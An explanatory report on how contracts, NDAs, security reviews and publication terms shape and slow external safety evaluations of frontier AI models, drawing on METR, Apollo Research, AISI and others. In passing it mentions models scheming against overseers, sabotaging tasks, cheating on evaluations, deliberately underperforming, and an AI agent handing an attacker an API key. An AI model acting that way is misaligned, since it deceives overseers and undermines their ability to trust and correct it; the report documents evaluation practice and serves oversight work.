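# Legal and contractual review of outside AI safety work, and whether agreements made in advance can shorten it

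## What outside safety work is and which agreements it needs

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, test those models for dangerous abilities and unwanted behavior. External evaluators, which are organizations separate from the developer, also test its models or examine its safety practices. METR, a nonprofit, measures how well AI agents handle long tasks on their own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against the people who oversee it. Transluce, another nonprofit, studies behaviors such as deception and manipulation. The British government tests models through the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and the US government does so through a center now called CAISSI, previously the US AI Safety Institute and then CAISI. Researchers at universities and small labs also produce code, datasets and methods that a developer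 may want to use.

Much of what these outsiders need is held by the AI developers, such as unreleased models, internal test results, and records of what AI agents did on company machines. Outsiders can get access only with the developer's permission, which usually comes as a legal document that the developer's lawyers have to accept before the work starts.

### Five kinds of work

The most familiar kind of outside safety work is testing before release. A developer lets an evaluator query a new model days or weeks before launch, and the evaluator runs its own tests and reports the results. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June. OpenAI supplied the final model and a "railfree" variant (presumably one without guardrails) through an API, an interface that lets outsiders query a model that stays on the developer's servers. It also supplied the model's raw chain of thought (the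 reasoning text a model produces before it answers), a setup guide, and written answers to a questionnaire. A standard NDA, a contract to keep specified information secret, covered the exchange.

Reviewing a developer's risk report is closer to refereeing a paper. The developer argues that its models pose little risk of a particular kind, and the outsider checks whether the evidence supports the argument, sometimes without using the model. The developer provides documents and answers questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's report of February 2026, drew on evidence including five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and replies to more than two dozen questions. For a pilot review in 2025, Anthropic also let METR interview key employees.

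An evaluator who wants to publish such a review needs terms on publication as well as secrecy, and publication terms can vary even when the work is nearly the same. In autumn 2026, METR published two reviews, sixteen days apart, of different sections of Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto the whole text or redact any part of it, though it made no redactions. The terms for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) let Anthropic redact non-public information and let METR tell readers when Anthropic had done so.

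In embedded evaluation, outsiders work inside the developer with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research argued for it in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before anyone tests the finished version. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in October. Some embedded evaluators get less access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from November, describes six weeks on site with a handful of models, selected internal evaluations and a large number of transcripts, which Transluce says is not employee-like access. Embedded evaluation needs a detailed access agreement, the contract that sets what an outsider may see, use and publish. Transluce's agreement covers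 who may enter the building, who pays for computing, and where to take a dispute.

Incident investigation starts after something has gone wrong. METR carried out a brief investigation after a 2026 hacking incident that involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. To learn what the agents did and how they reasoned, the investigator needs logs and transcripts from the developer. An agreement to test a finished model through an API may not give the investigator a right to these records. If it doesn't, the parties must amend it or write a new one, possibly while the developer's lawyers are preparing for claims.

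Finally, a developer may adopt outside code, data or methods. If outsiders only give advice, an NDA is enough. For example, when OpenAI was preparing gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) anyone can download, it deliberately trained a version for harm to estimate what a malicious user could get out of the model. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing the method. OpenAI adopted some of their recommendations and gave its reasons for declining the rest. Adopting software or datasets is harder because the developer needs a license, which is permission from whoever owns the rights, often with conditions on commercial use or redistribution. An outside team that assembled its dataset from a dozen sources may not be able to grant one.

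Evaluators also have confidential material to protect. A test loses much of its value once the developer has seen the questions, since the answers can end up in training data. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports on evaluations that use secure computation to hide the questions from the developer, and quotes Google DeepMind researchers as writing that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Without such technology, the NDA has to bind the developer as well as the evaluator.

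### The documents

Five types of document do most of the work.

| Document | What it settles | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | What any customer may do with a released model | Tests of public models from an ordinary account |
| NDA | Which information the parties must keep secret, and for how long | Testing before release; advice on methods |
| Access agreement | What the outsider may see, use and publish, and on what conditions | Risk-report reviews; embedded evaluation; incident investigation |
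| Memorandum of understanding | What a government institute and a developer intend to do together, usually without binding force | Government testing |
| License | What a developer may do with someone else's code or data | Adoption of outside work |

Real contracts mix these. OpenAI's published excerpts from its agreements with assessors call the assessor a "Supplier" and cover secrecy, approval of publications and rights over the assessor's own results. One clause lets the supplier use its results for noncommercial research, either by keeping that right or by receiving it back from OpenAI under license. The license option will surprise academics, who tend to assume that they own their results.

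The same excerpts classify the terms of the agreement as confidential information, so an evaluator negotiating for the first time cannot ask a previous one what terms it got. The few clauses OpenAI has published help, but they fall well short of a contract that a newcomer could copy.

### How deep the access goes

"Access" can mean very different things, and lawyers worry more as access increases. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels, each combining access to the model, information about it, and time.

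At AL1, the evaluator has black-box access. It can send the model requests and read the outputs, including the chain of thought and the outputs of variants without safety training. It gets only basic information about how the developer built and tested the model. The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation fits AL1, at least in its model access.

AL2 adds a partial view of the internals and more of the developer's documentation. An evaluator might fine-tune the model on its own data, or see log-probabilities, which measure the likelihood the model assigns to each possible next word or word fragment. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic provided access near this level when they gave AISI and CAISI details of their safeguards' architecture, known vulnerabilities, and the scores their safety filters assigned.

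AL3 gives an evaluator white-box access, meaning full inspection of the model's internals, and comprehensive information such as complete internal test reports. The evaluator could read the model's activations (the values the network computes as it runs) for signs that it is deliberately underperforming on a test. Researchers have used white-box methods on open models, but according to Charnock and colleagues, no external evaluator had piloted them on a closed model as of January 2026.

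The legal stakes rise quickly from one access level to the next. Even log-probabilities can let an evaluator work out parts of a model's architecture. Charnock and colleagues nonetheless consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for developers, because API access and NDAs can contain most of the remaining risk. They judged current practice from public documents, so they may have missed private arrangements that already go further. Their point about APIs is useful to a negotiator because the contract has less to protect if the weights never leave the developer's servers.

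### What a developer wants from an outsider

The purpose of the work also shapes the contract. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, distinguishes three purposes in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Confirmation means checking the developer's own work by rerunning its tests, reviewing its methods, or examining whether its evidence supports its conclusions. Robustness means testing the same safety claims with different methods, which may include attacks on the model's safeguards. Supplementation means providing expertise or staff that the developer lacks, such as biologists who can judge whether a model's laboratory advice would work.

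Reviewing a risk report counts as confirmation, and the contract mostly covers documents. Testing before release usually measures robustness, so the evaluator needs hands-on access to the model and explicit permission to attack it. Supplementation resembles ordinary consulting because the developer commissions the work for internal use, and a right to publish may not come up unless the expert asks for it. The Forum built its scheme around assessments that a developer arranges as part of its own risk process, so incident investigation fits it badly.

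The Frontier Model Forum also advises giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary". This is standard security practice, but the developer generally decides what is necessary here, and an evaluator looking for problems nobody has thought of cannot list in advance the files it will need. In October 2026, Anthropic set itself the different aim of closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. A contract written to keep disclosure to the minimum will not achieve that aim.

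### Why a contract is needed at all

Researchers who know and trust each other still need an agreement, partly because trade-secret law generally protects information only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer that showed an unreleased model to outsiders without an NDA would risk losing that protection. Under one of OpenAI's excerpts, most confidentiality duties lapse after two years, but those covering a trade secret continue as long as it remains one.

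The secrets include more than code. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Evaluators often work for several competing companies, and Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator could unintentionally carry know-how from one company to another.

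Attackers can also steal from evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and had later probed its public systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR (2026) sorts the information it holds into six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within the organization, and a developer's lawyers will want to see a similar scheme before they sign.

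Anyone can open an account to use a released model, but the terms of service typically forbid customers to bypass safeguards or reverse-engineer the model, and much adversarial testing consists of doing so. A researcher who gets a chatbot to explain a dangerous procedure may be doing useful work while breaching a contract. A safe harbor, a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from legal action or loss of their accounts, removes some of this risk. So does a signed agreement that specifically permits the tests.

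Findings can also harm the developer. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote about the automated-R&D section of Anthropic's February risk report, saying that it did "not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. Customers, regulators and opposing lawyers can read such findings, so a developer will want some say over them. An evaluator whose reputation depends on candor will want to limit that say.

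Whether the evaluator is protected also depends on the contract. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the GPT-5.6 Sol post only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Under the written terms, however, OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to mistake the evaluation for formal oversight. METR also defended the arrangement as a way to try out third-party evaluation without the "additional friction of a formalized oversight relationship". That defense is fair while relations are good, but an unwritten understanding protects an evaluator much less in a dispute, which is when the evaluator would need protection.

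### The question of delay

Legal and contractual delays matter because the time for testing is already short. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, whereas the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. If an evaluator has five working days and spends three negotiating an indemnity clause (a promise by one side to cover the other's losses), only two remain for testing, so the contract has to be in place before the evaluator gets access to the model.

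Negotiating such an agreement takes specialist labor. In early 2026 METR ran a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gives the assessment window as four weeks. A law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), advised METR on structuring the project and negotiating the agreements. Charnock and colleagues suggest that common standards would leave the parties less to negotiate each time. That seems likely for routine terms such as data handling, but less likely for the right to publish, because the two sides want different things.

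A developer knows roughly when it will release a model, but it can't predict when an incident will happen. If an investigator has to negotiate for weeks before starting work, logs may have expired and the company may have settled on its own account of events. How much of that delay comes from legal review, rather than security checks, engineering work or reluctance? Could the parties complete the legal review in advance, so that they need to sign only a page or two in an emergency?

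## How a request passes through a company, and where the time goes

Suppose that a nonprofit with eight staff wants to spend two weeks testing a developer's unreleased model. It plans to give the model coding tasks, read its chain of thought, and see whether it quietly sabotages any of them. The nonprofit has never worked with this developer. Before it can send a prompt, it has to satisfy a research team, a security team, several lawyers and the engineers who run the model. The order below is common when a company lets a new partner handle its confidential information, though some companies order the steps differently and may merge or skip some.

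### The research sponsor

The request needs a sponsor inside the company, usually a researcher on a safety or evaluations team who wants the work done. Company lawyers rarely start a review because an outsider has written to them. They want a colleague to explain what the project is for, which model it concerns and what the company gets out of it. The sponsor also has to find the computing budget and persuade whoever runs the release that outsiders should see the model before customers do.

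The sponsor needs a plan from the nonprofit that is specific enough to forward. A request for "as much access as possible" will stall because nobody can approve it. A request for "two named people, 14 days, text outputs and chain of thought, no fine-tuning" gives each later reviewer something to approve or reject. The sponsor will also ask who pays the evaluator, and it helps to have an answer ready. METR, for example, publishes a conflict-of-interest policy, takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It discloses that it uses large amounts of free model access from those companies.

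Requests can also stall at this stage because the sponsor has other work. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer may have no staff with experience of the safeguards that outside access requires, or those staff may have no time to spare. They suggest appointing a dedicated liaison, as is done for audits in other industries. Without one, a request can sit untouched for two weeks because its sponsor is busy with a launch or has moved to another team.

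### The NDA

The NDA comes early because the developer can't discuss much without it. Until the nonprofit signs, the sponsor may be unable to confirm that the model exists, let alone say when it will come out. The developer's lawyers normally send their own template. If the nonprofit changes nothing, a contracts manager can often approve it without consulting anyone senior.

The nonprofit may have good reasons to change the NDA. It will want the confidentiality duties to bind both parties, so that its test questions are protected, and it will want to know whether the NDA covers its own findings, which would affect its right to publish. Each edit moves the document from the contracts manager to a lawyer. Universities add a further delay, because a professor usually has no authority to sign for the institution, and the office that does has its own queue.

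### Security review

Next the developer's security team decides whether the nonprofit can be trusted with what it has asked for. The team asks where the nonprofit keeps transcripts, who can read them, how staff log in, and how soon anyone would notice a break-in. A small organization that has never documented these practices will spend most of the review doing so.

The fullest public guide to what a security team might demand is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense and security think tank. It draws on the views of 39 experts, gathered in three online workshops between October and December 2025 and in individual consultations. Google supported the project. Staff of frontier developers attended, as did evaluators, including Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo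 Research. The framework covers closed models and private or independent evaluators, but not testing by government regulators. It is best read as a list of what informed people worry about, because the researchers call their severity ratings indicative and say that some of the threats are hypothetical.

Their matrix rates seven types of access for the ways each could go wrong. Ordinary querying gets a "high" rating only for jailbreaks, inputs that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. It gets a "medium" for model theft, because someone could collect enough outputs to train a copy (distillation). Evaluation data and results rate "high" for accidental exposure, so the security team will also worry about the nonprofit's own findings. Changing a model's internals, which includes fine-tuning, gets the worst ratings.

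The access label in the nonprofit's request can also cause confusion. Hurel and colleagues borrow Charnock and colleagues' three access levels but move raw chain of thought from AL1 to AL2. If the nonprofit requests "AL1" in Charnock's sense and the security team works from the RUSI table, they will disagree about whether the request includes raw chain of thought. The nonprofit can avoid this by listing the data it needs.

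Hurel and colleagues recommend technical, procedural and contractual safeguards. The contractual ones matter most here because the lawyers will have to write them into the access agreement.

| Risk | Contract terms in the RUSI framework |
|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Protection of intellectual property; destruction of data |
| Reconstruction of the developer's methods | Non-compete clauses on intellectual property; a ban on logging outputs in a way that would support distillation |
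| Jailbreaks | Responsible disclosure of what the evaluator finds |
| Use of the model to cause harm | A duty to report dangerous capabilities to the developer within a set number of hours; liability waivers or a safe harbor for good-faith research |
| Accidental exposure | Notice of incidents; joint security standards |
| Stolen logins or keys | Notice of breaches; joint security standards; a security assessment of the evaluator before access begins |
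| Access that outlasts the project | Expiry dates; termination procedures; a search for dormant accounts |

The framework makes the developer and evaluator jointly responsible for all of these terms, and the developer alone responsible for the technical safeguards. Some terms, such as an expiry date, should take an afternoon to agree because nobody has much reason to oppose them. Data destruction is harder, because an evaluator that deletes its transcripts can't defend its findings if someone challenges them a year later. The ban on distillation-style logging also needs careful wording, since an evaluator has to log outputs to evaluate anything. The security assessment probably takes the most time, because it has to finish before access starts. Hurel and colleagues give no durations for any of these steps.

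Developers have some reason for caution. In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and the full model ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. But the invented nonprofit would query a model that stays on the developer's servers, so it could not cause that kind of leak, and it should say so on the first page of its security answers.

### What a prepared evaluator can show

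A well-prepared evaluator can answer most of the questionnaire with documents it already has. In February 2026 METR published an account of its confidentiality practices that a new evaluator could use as a template. Staff mark Slack channels and documents with one of six confidentiality levels, so nobody has to remember how sensitive each one is. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and staff call its developer "the playful-panda lab" even when both speakers know the company's name. Only the people working on an evaluation can generate or read the model's outputs, and they work in a private copy of METR's code.

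Much of the policy concerns conversation. New staff practice deflecting awkward questions in mock interviews. The policy warns them about calendar entries that show up on meeting-room screens, betting on prediction markets, and confirming that METR does *not* have access to some model, since a listener can work out by elimination which models it does have. Staff also log in with strong authentication from approved devices, and alerts not resolved within 12 hours are escalated.

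METR also holds a Type I certification under SOC 2, an auditing standard for organizations that handle other people's data. A Type I report covers whether the controls are suitably designed at a given date, while a Type II report covers whether they worked over a period of months. A Type I report will shorten the questionnaire, but a careful security team will still ask what has gone wrong in practice.

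In a security update, METR (2026) describes how attackers stole its API key and probed its systems, both within three months of the February account. In March a researcher with no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, which held a METR key for public models. The researcher's app, written largely by AI, had a flaw that silently turned off its login page. An attacker found the server, asked one of the agents for the key, and got it. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 in credits, which the developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations routinely produce heavy traffic and strange errors, and because the key had no spending limit.

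The second incident came closer to revealing material developers care about. In May, while attackers were probing its public systems, METR accidentally exposed a query tool with a bug that could be used to reach unpublished evaluation data. The database included some outputs from sensitive models by mistake. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR took the tool offline and paid a bounty. METR believes the attackers never discovered the bug.

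People and software still got past the policies that were in place. But the update also describes steps a security team would want to see after a breach. METR revoked the researcher's access, replaced the exposed keys, told the developer concerned and kept it informed, which is roughly what a breach-notice clause would require. It brought in the security firm Calif to check its findings. It has since hired a security lead, separated its public systems from its internal ones and set alerts for unusual use of its keys. It also sorts its data into four categories, from published material to trade secrets such as training methods. The third category includes outputs from private models and hidden chains of thought, which are kept behind information barriers. The invented nonprofit could attach a similar scheme to its application.

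An organization of eight people could not easily afford the rest. METR, by contrast, reported in an August 2026 notice under its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. The smaller organization may do better to ask for less, for example by leaving all transcripts on the developer's servers and giving logins to only two people. The security team then has less to check, but the work is somewhat less independent because the developer holds the evidence.

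### The access agreement

The developer's lawyers draft the access agreement while the security team works or after it has finished. More people have a say at this stage than at any other. A commercial lawyer writes the draft, but the research lead has to confirm the scope, the communications team will care about publication, and someone senior may have to accept liability. The nonprofit may be represented by a director and a volunteer lawyer.

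Most of the argument will probably be about publication and liability. Other delays come from repeated review. The security team's conditions become clauses in the agreement, so a late security finding reopens a draft the lawyers thought they had finished. The nonprofit may discover that it needs to fine-tune the model after all, which changes the access level and sends the request back to security. And each time one department comments on a draft, the wait for the other departments' reviews starts again.

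Joint projects multiply the review work. Neal & Leroy, which advised METR on its early-2026 pilot with four developers, says the project combined technical access, non-public information, a private report for each company and one public report on all of them. Each developer presumably had to accept what the other three could learn about it from the public report.

Charnock and colleagues hope that common standards will shorten negotiation. One of these standards, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for external evaluations and calls for "sufficient technical access", but the parties would still have to agree on what is sufficient for each model and test.

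### Privacy and intellectual property

Privacy lawyers ask whether the work will involve information about identifiable people. For coding tasks that the nonprofit wrote itself, the answer is no and the review can be short. If the nonprofit wanted transcripts of real use, it would be asking for customers' conversations and perhaps employees' names. The lawyers would then have to check what the developer promised those people, and might want engineers to remove personal details before the developer shares the transcripts.

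Intellectual-property lawyers ask who will own the results and whether the nonprofit evaluator has the right to use its own test materials. This review stalls when the evaluator can't say where its files came from. An evaluator that has kept a list of sources and licenses can answer in a day, but one that copied code from forty repositories two years ago may need weeks to reconstruct the list, and the developer's lawyers can do little to help.

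### Technical setup

After the agreements are signed, engineers still have to create accounts, set permissions, expose the chain of thought and keep a particular version of the model running. Keeping one version running is awkward before a release because the model keeps changing. Charnock and colleagues warn that it may change so much over 20 business days that the evaluator ends up testing something different from what the company ships. The engineers may also be rebuilding the system that serves the model before a launch deadline, with little time to help an outside evaluator whose access key doesn't work.

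Usage limits can also slow an evaluator who has a working key. In July 2026 Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon hit its usage limits. A contract may grant 14 days of access while the limits allow far less than 14 days of testing. An evaluator should therefore ask for the agreement to state a minimum rate of use as well as the dates.

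### An invented timetable

The figures in the following table are made up for illustration and are in calendar days. They assume that the nonprofit has already found a sponsor and that nobody is stalling.

| Stage | Length | One after another | Middle three in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDA | 10 days | Days 1–10 | Days 1–10 |
| Security review | 20 days | Days 11–30 | Days 11–30 |
| Access agreement | 30 days | Days 31–60 | Days 11–40 |
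| Privacy and intellectual property | 10 days | Days 61–70 | Days 11–20 |
| Technical setup | 10 days | Days 71–80 | Days 41–50 |

The stages take 80 days if done in sequence. If the three middle stages start together, they take 30 days, the length of the slowest, and the total falls to 50. That is probably optimistic, because the access agreement depends partly on what the security team finds.

Suppose the developer opens a 14-day testing window before release (also an invented but plausible figure). If the nonprofit applies on the day the window opens, it gets a working key 66 days after the window closes, or 36 days after if the middle stages overlap. To begin testing on the first day, it would have to apply 80 days before the window opens, or 50 if the stages overlap, and the developer may not know its release date that early.

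In the parallel version, shortening one of the simultaneous stages saves time only while it is the slowest of them. Halving the security review to 10 days saves nothing, because everyone is still waiting for the access agreement. Halving the access agreement to 15 days saves only 10 days, because the security review then becomes the slowest stage. Halving both brings the total down to 35 days, still much longer than the window. Security review and setup, which are not legal work, together take 30 days.

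Exchanges can go much faster when the parties know each other. METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* on March 12, 2026, nine days after Anthropic shared the unredacted document under review. The two had already done a similar pilot review in 2025, and METR was reading documents, which needs less engineering than testing a model. Still, the case suggests that the work need not be slow once the paperwork and trust are in place.

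### Public evidence of delay

Evaluators have complained about access for years, and the British government's experience is the best-known early case. At London Tech Week in June 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would give British researchers early access to their models (Morrison, *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*). That November, at the AI Safety Summit, he announced that AI companies would let governments see their systems early, but there were few details (Perrigo, 2023, *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit*).

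By the following spring, some companies appeared not to be keeping the promise. The AI Safety Newsletter, summarizing reporting by Politico, wrote that only Google DeepMind had given AISI its models before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3 without a testing window for the institute. Its co-founder Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". The difficulty could have been legal, technical or something else.

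Access then improved but remained uneven. Hurel and colleagues report that AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. But in March 2025 Google DeepMind, the only company that had shared a model in the first round, released Gemini 2.5 Pro without giving AISI access beforehand, as TIME confirmed that August in *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*. A spokesperson said the company had shared the model with AISI, but this evidently happened after release. DeepMind had been through the process with AISI before, so unfamiliar paperwork is an unlikely explanation.

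Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators tend to get days rather than weeks for testing. They found that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or rerun ones that fail, so they find mainly the obvious problems. Six months later, some testers told Axios that their time was shrinking, in some cases from weeks to days. Axios did not say how many testers or which companies, so its report is good evidence that the problem persists but weak evidence of its size.

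A testing window runs from the day access begins to the day of release, so it doesn't include the time a request waits for approval. A short window therefore doesn't show that approval was slow. An evaluator could sign a contract in a day and get only a weekend with the model, or wait three months for the contract and then get a month.

### Why public dates don't identify the cause

Measuring how much time lawyers take would require the dates when the evaluator applied, when each side sent and returned each draft, when they signed, and when the key first worked. The public usually learns only the release date and the date of the evaluator's report. METR's list of updates, for instance, shows when each review or evaluation appeared. METR treats the timelines of its evaluations of unreleased models as among its most restricted information, so an evaluator that wanted to publish the missing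 dates might not be free to.

Even with complete dates, people could disagree about how much of the delay to blame on the lawyers. In the parallel timetable above, the access agreement takes 30 days but adds only 10 to the total, because the security review would have taken 20 days anyway. Both figures are correct, but the 10 is more useful to someone trying to shorten the process, because it is the most time that a faster agreement alone could save.

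Unwillingness is even harder to detect. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, reported that no rulebook obliged developers to share their models for evaluation. A company that would prefer not to be tested can leave a draft contract unanswered until the model is released, and the nonprofit can't distinguish this from a delay caused by an overworked legal department. The two causes can also overlap, since lawyers work first on what their executives care about. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because developers give access voluntarily, evaluators "have to stay on their good side", and that this seems to lead to short testing windows. An evaluator in that position will hesitate to complain publicly about a slow contract.

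A British government paper from September 2025, cited by Hurel and colleagues, gives several reasons why evaluators struggle to get information. Companies worry about commercial secrets, security and privacy, and they lack established ways of sharing information. Any of these could cause a delay recorded as "waiting for legal", because lawyers have to write a contract clause to address each one.

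Evaluators could improve the evidence with little effort by keeping a log of every request, noting when a draft changed hands, who had it, and what question was holding it up. Several evaluators could then pool the durations without naming any developer or model, though they should first check that their NDAs allow even that.

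## Confidentiality and the right to publish

An evaluator's right to publish its findings depends on two parts of its contract. The NDA defines which information is confidential, and the publication clause sets out what the evaluator must do before it releases a report. A generous publication clause helps little if the NDA defines the evaluator's findings as the developer's confidential information, so a negotiator should read that definition first.

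### What counts as confidential

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 define confidential information very broadly. The definition covers any information about the company that the assessor receives or gains access to during the work, whether or not OpenAI marks it as confidential. It also covers the assessor's own work product and all outputs of OpenAI's unreleased models. If an assessor counts how often an unreleased model lies to its users, the count is OpenAI's confidential information, even though OpenAI didn't know it until the assessor worked it out.

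A developer has reasons to want a broad definition of confidential information that includes findings. Test scores can show competitors how strong the next model is, and transcripts can reveal how it reasons. The concern about scores mostly disappears once the model is on sale. A narrower definition would cover what the developer hands over, such as the model, documents and answers to questions, and would list separately any findings that must stay secret until release.

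The same OpenAI definition comes with duties only for the assessor. METR's agreement with Anthropic was mutual, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

### Exceptions and expiry

NDAs normally exempt information that is already public, that the evaluator already had, or that it received from someone free to share it. One of OpenAI's excerpts also exempts information that the evaluator's staff developed independently and without access to OpenAI's secrets. The evaluator has to prove that an exception applies, so it should keep dated records of what it knew before it signed. METR's rule that only the people working on an evaluation can see a model's outputs would help, because other staff could then show that they developed their ideas independently.

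In practice, an NDA also restricts what evaluators say about public matters. METR tells its staff to base any comment about a developer on public information alone. Staff may say that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends, but except in official communications, they should not say that no company is close to a certain capability, because a listener may assume they have inside knowledge. Outsiders who have not signed an NDA can therefore speculate more freely than better-informed evaluators who have.

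The two-year limit in OpenAI's excerpts runs separately for each disclosure, so it expires six months later for a document the evaluator received in month six than for one it received at the start. Findings that have to wait two years are probably more useful to historians than to customers, because they will usually concern a model that few people still use. New models arrive quickly: METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025 and its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

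### Who may know

OpenAI's excerpts let an evaluator disclose information when a law or court order requires it. The evaluator must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. The excerpts contain no exception for a voluntary warning.

Suppose an evaluator finds that an unreleased model gives usable instructions for making a dangerous pathogen, and the developer does nothing about it. If the evaluator wants to tell AISI without a court order, it would need the developer's written permission under terms like these. US law offers limited help. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 shields individuals from trade-secret liability if they disclose a secret in confidence to a US official or a lawyer. But the disclosure must be made only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, and a model can be dangerous without anyone having broken one.

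An evaluator should therefore ask for a clause that names the government bodies it may warn, describes the kind of danger that would justify a warning, and requires the evaluator to tell the developer at the same time. The developer will want to know how those bodies protect secrets, since public institutions have disclosure rules of their own. A separate sentence should confirm that nothing in the agreement stops an individual from using a lawful whistleblower channel. Evaluators can also ask about whistleblowing at the developer. For its 2025 pilot review, METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the material behind it.

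Limits on who may see the evidence also affect the quality of the work. The blog Planned Obsolescence, whose author ran METR's Frontier Risk Report project, describes months in which only a very small group at METR could discuss everything the companies had shared. When the group could talk to more colleagues and peers, those people raised many considerations it had missed. In a related exercise inside Anthropic, only one METR employee knew the confidential information, and he kept a "poker face" in meetings with his manager for three weeks. An agreement could avoid some of this by letting the evaluator name two or three outside reviewers who sign the same NDA.

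The parties also need to settle whether the evaluator may disclose that the project exists. While METR was reviewing the February 2026 risk report, Anthropic let it say so publicly. When people know about a review, they can ask why a promised report hasn't been published. A developer may object that announcing a test reveals that an unreleased model exists, but the agreement can allow the announcement on the release date, or after a fixed period if the model isn't released.

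### When a project ends early

Projects can end because the developer cancels a model, the two sides fall out, or the evaluator runs out of money. Under OpenAI's excerpts, a model is non-public if the company has not released it to the general public by the evaluator's proposed publication date. A model that OpenAI shelves or uses only internally therefore stays non-public indefinitely. Findings about internal use, the stage that worries Apollo Research, would be among the hardest to publish.

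The agreement should state whether the evaluator can keep its transcripts, publish its findings so far, and say who ended the project if it ends early. If the agreement doesn't cover these points and defines confidential information broadly, a developer can prevent publication by withdrawing.

### Four publication terms

The table runs from the weakest term for the evaluator to the strongest.

| Publication term | What the developer may do with a draft |
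|---|---|
| Prior approval | Block the report or require changes to any part of it |
| Confidentiality review | Remove secret information, but not conclusions |
| Notice only | Read the draft and comment; the evaluator decides what to change |
| Free publication | Nothing; it may see the report when everyone else does |

Prior approval is the easiest term for a developer's lawyers to accept, because they can postpone every difficult decision until they see the text. A developer with a veto may also share more than it otherwise would. Anthropic held a general veto over METR's review of the February 2026 risk report because, according to METR, the two were still piloting the process. Anthropic didn't use the veto, even though METR judged the report's evidence inadequate.

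METR also protected itself by publishing two versions of that review. One covered the risk report as it stood on April 27, and the other accounted for corrections Anthropic was expected to make. Readers can see, for example, that METR withdrew an objection to Anthropic's statement that none of the 16 staff surveyed thought the model met a certain threshold. One of the 16 had never directly answered the question, and METR expected Anthropic to say so. METR sent both versions to Anthropic on April 27 and published them on May 8, so Anthropic's final review took at most 11 days, though it had seen a draft on April 14.

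Confidentiality review, the next term, protects the developer's secrets, which is the protection a developer can most easily justify. Its weakness is that readers can't see what the developer removed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) offers a partial remedy. Anthropic gave METR the full and redacted versions of its own report and asked METR to judge the redactions publicly. METR considered what kind of material Anthropic had removed, whether its reasons were sound, whether it had balanced its commercial interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing material affected any of METR's disagreements. METR found the redactions justified on balance. An evaluator could publish the same kind of assessment when a developer redacts the evaluator's report.

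Advance notice gives the developer time to correct mistakes, prepare a response and fix any vulnerability described in the report. Even optional comments can change a report substantially. An earlier draft of METR's 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version listed 9 and 3. METR attributes part of the change to improvements that Anthropic made, and some of the final issues were new. Anthropic's report improved, but a reader who sees only the final count will underestimate how much METR had found wrong.

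Readers can be most confident in a report when the evaluator was free to publish it, but that freedom is easiest to get when the evaluator doesn't need the developer's help. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2026. Twelve were partnerships with companies, and METR did the other three without company involvement. Those three all concern Chinese models from DeepSeek or Qwen, which release their weights.

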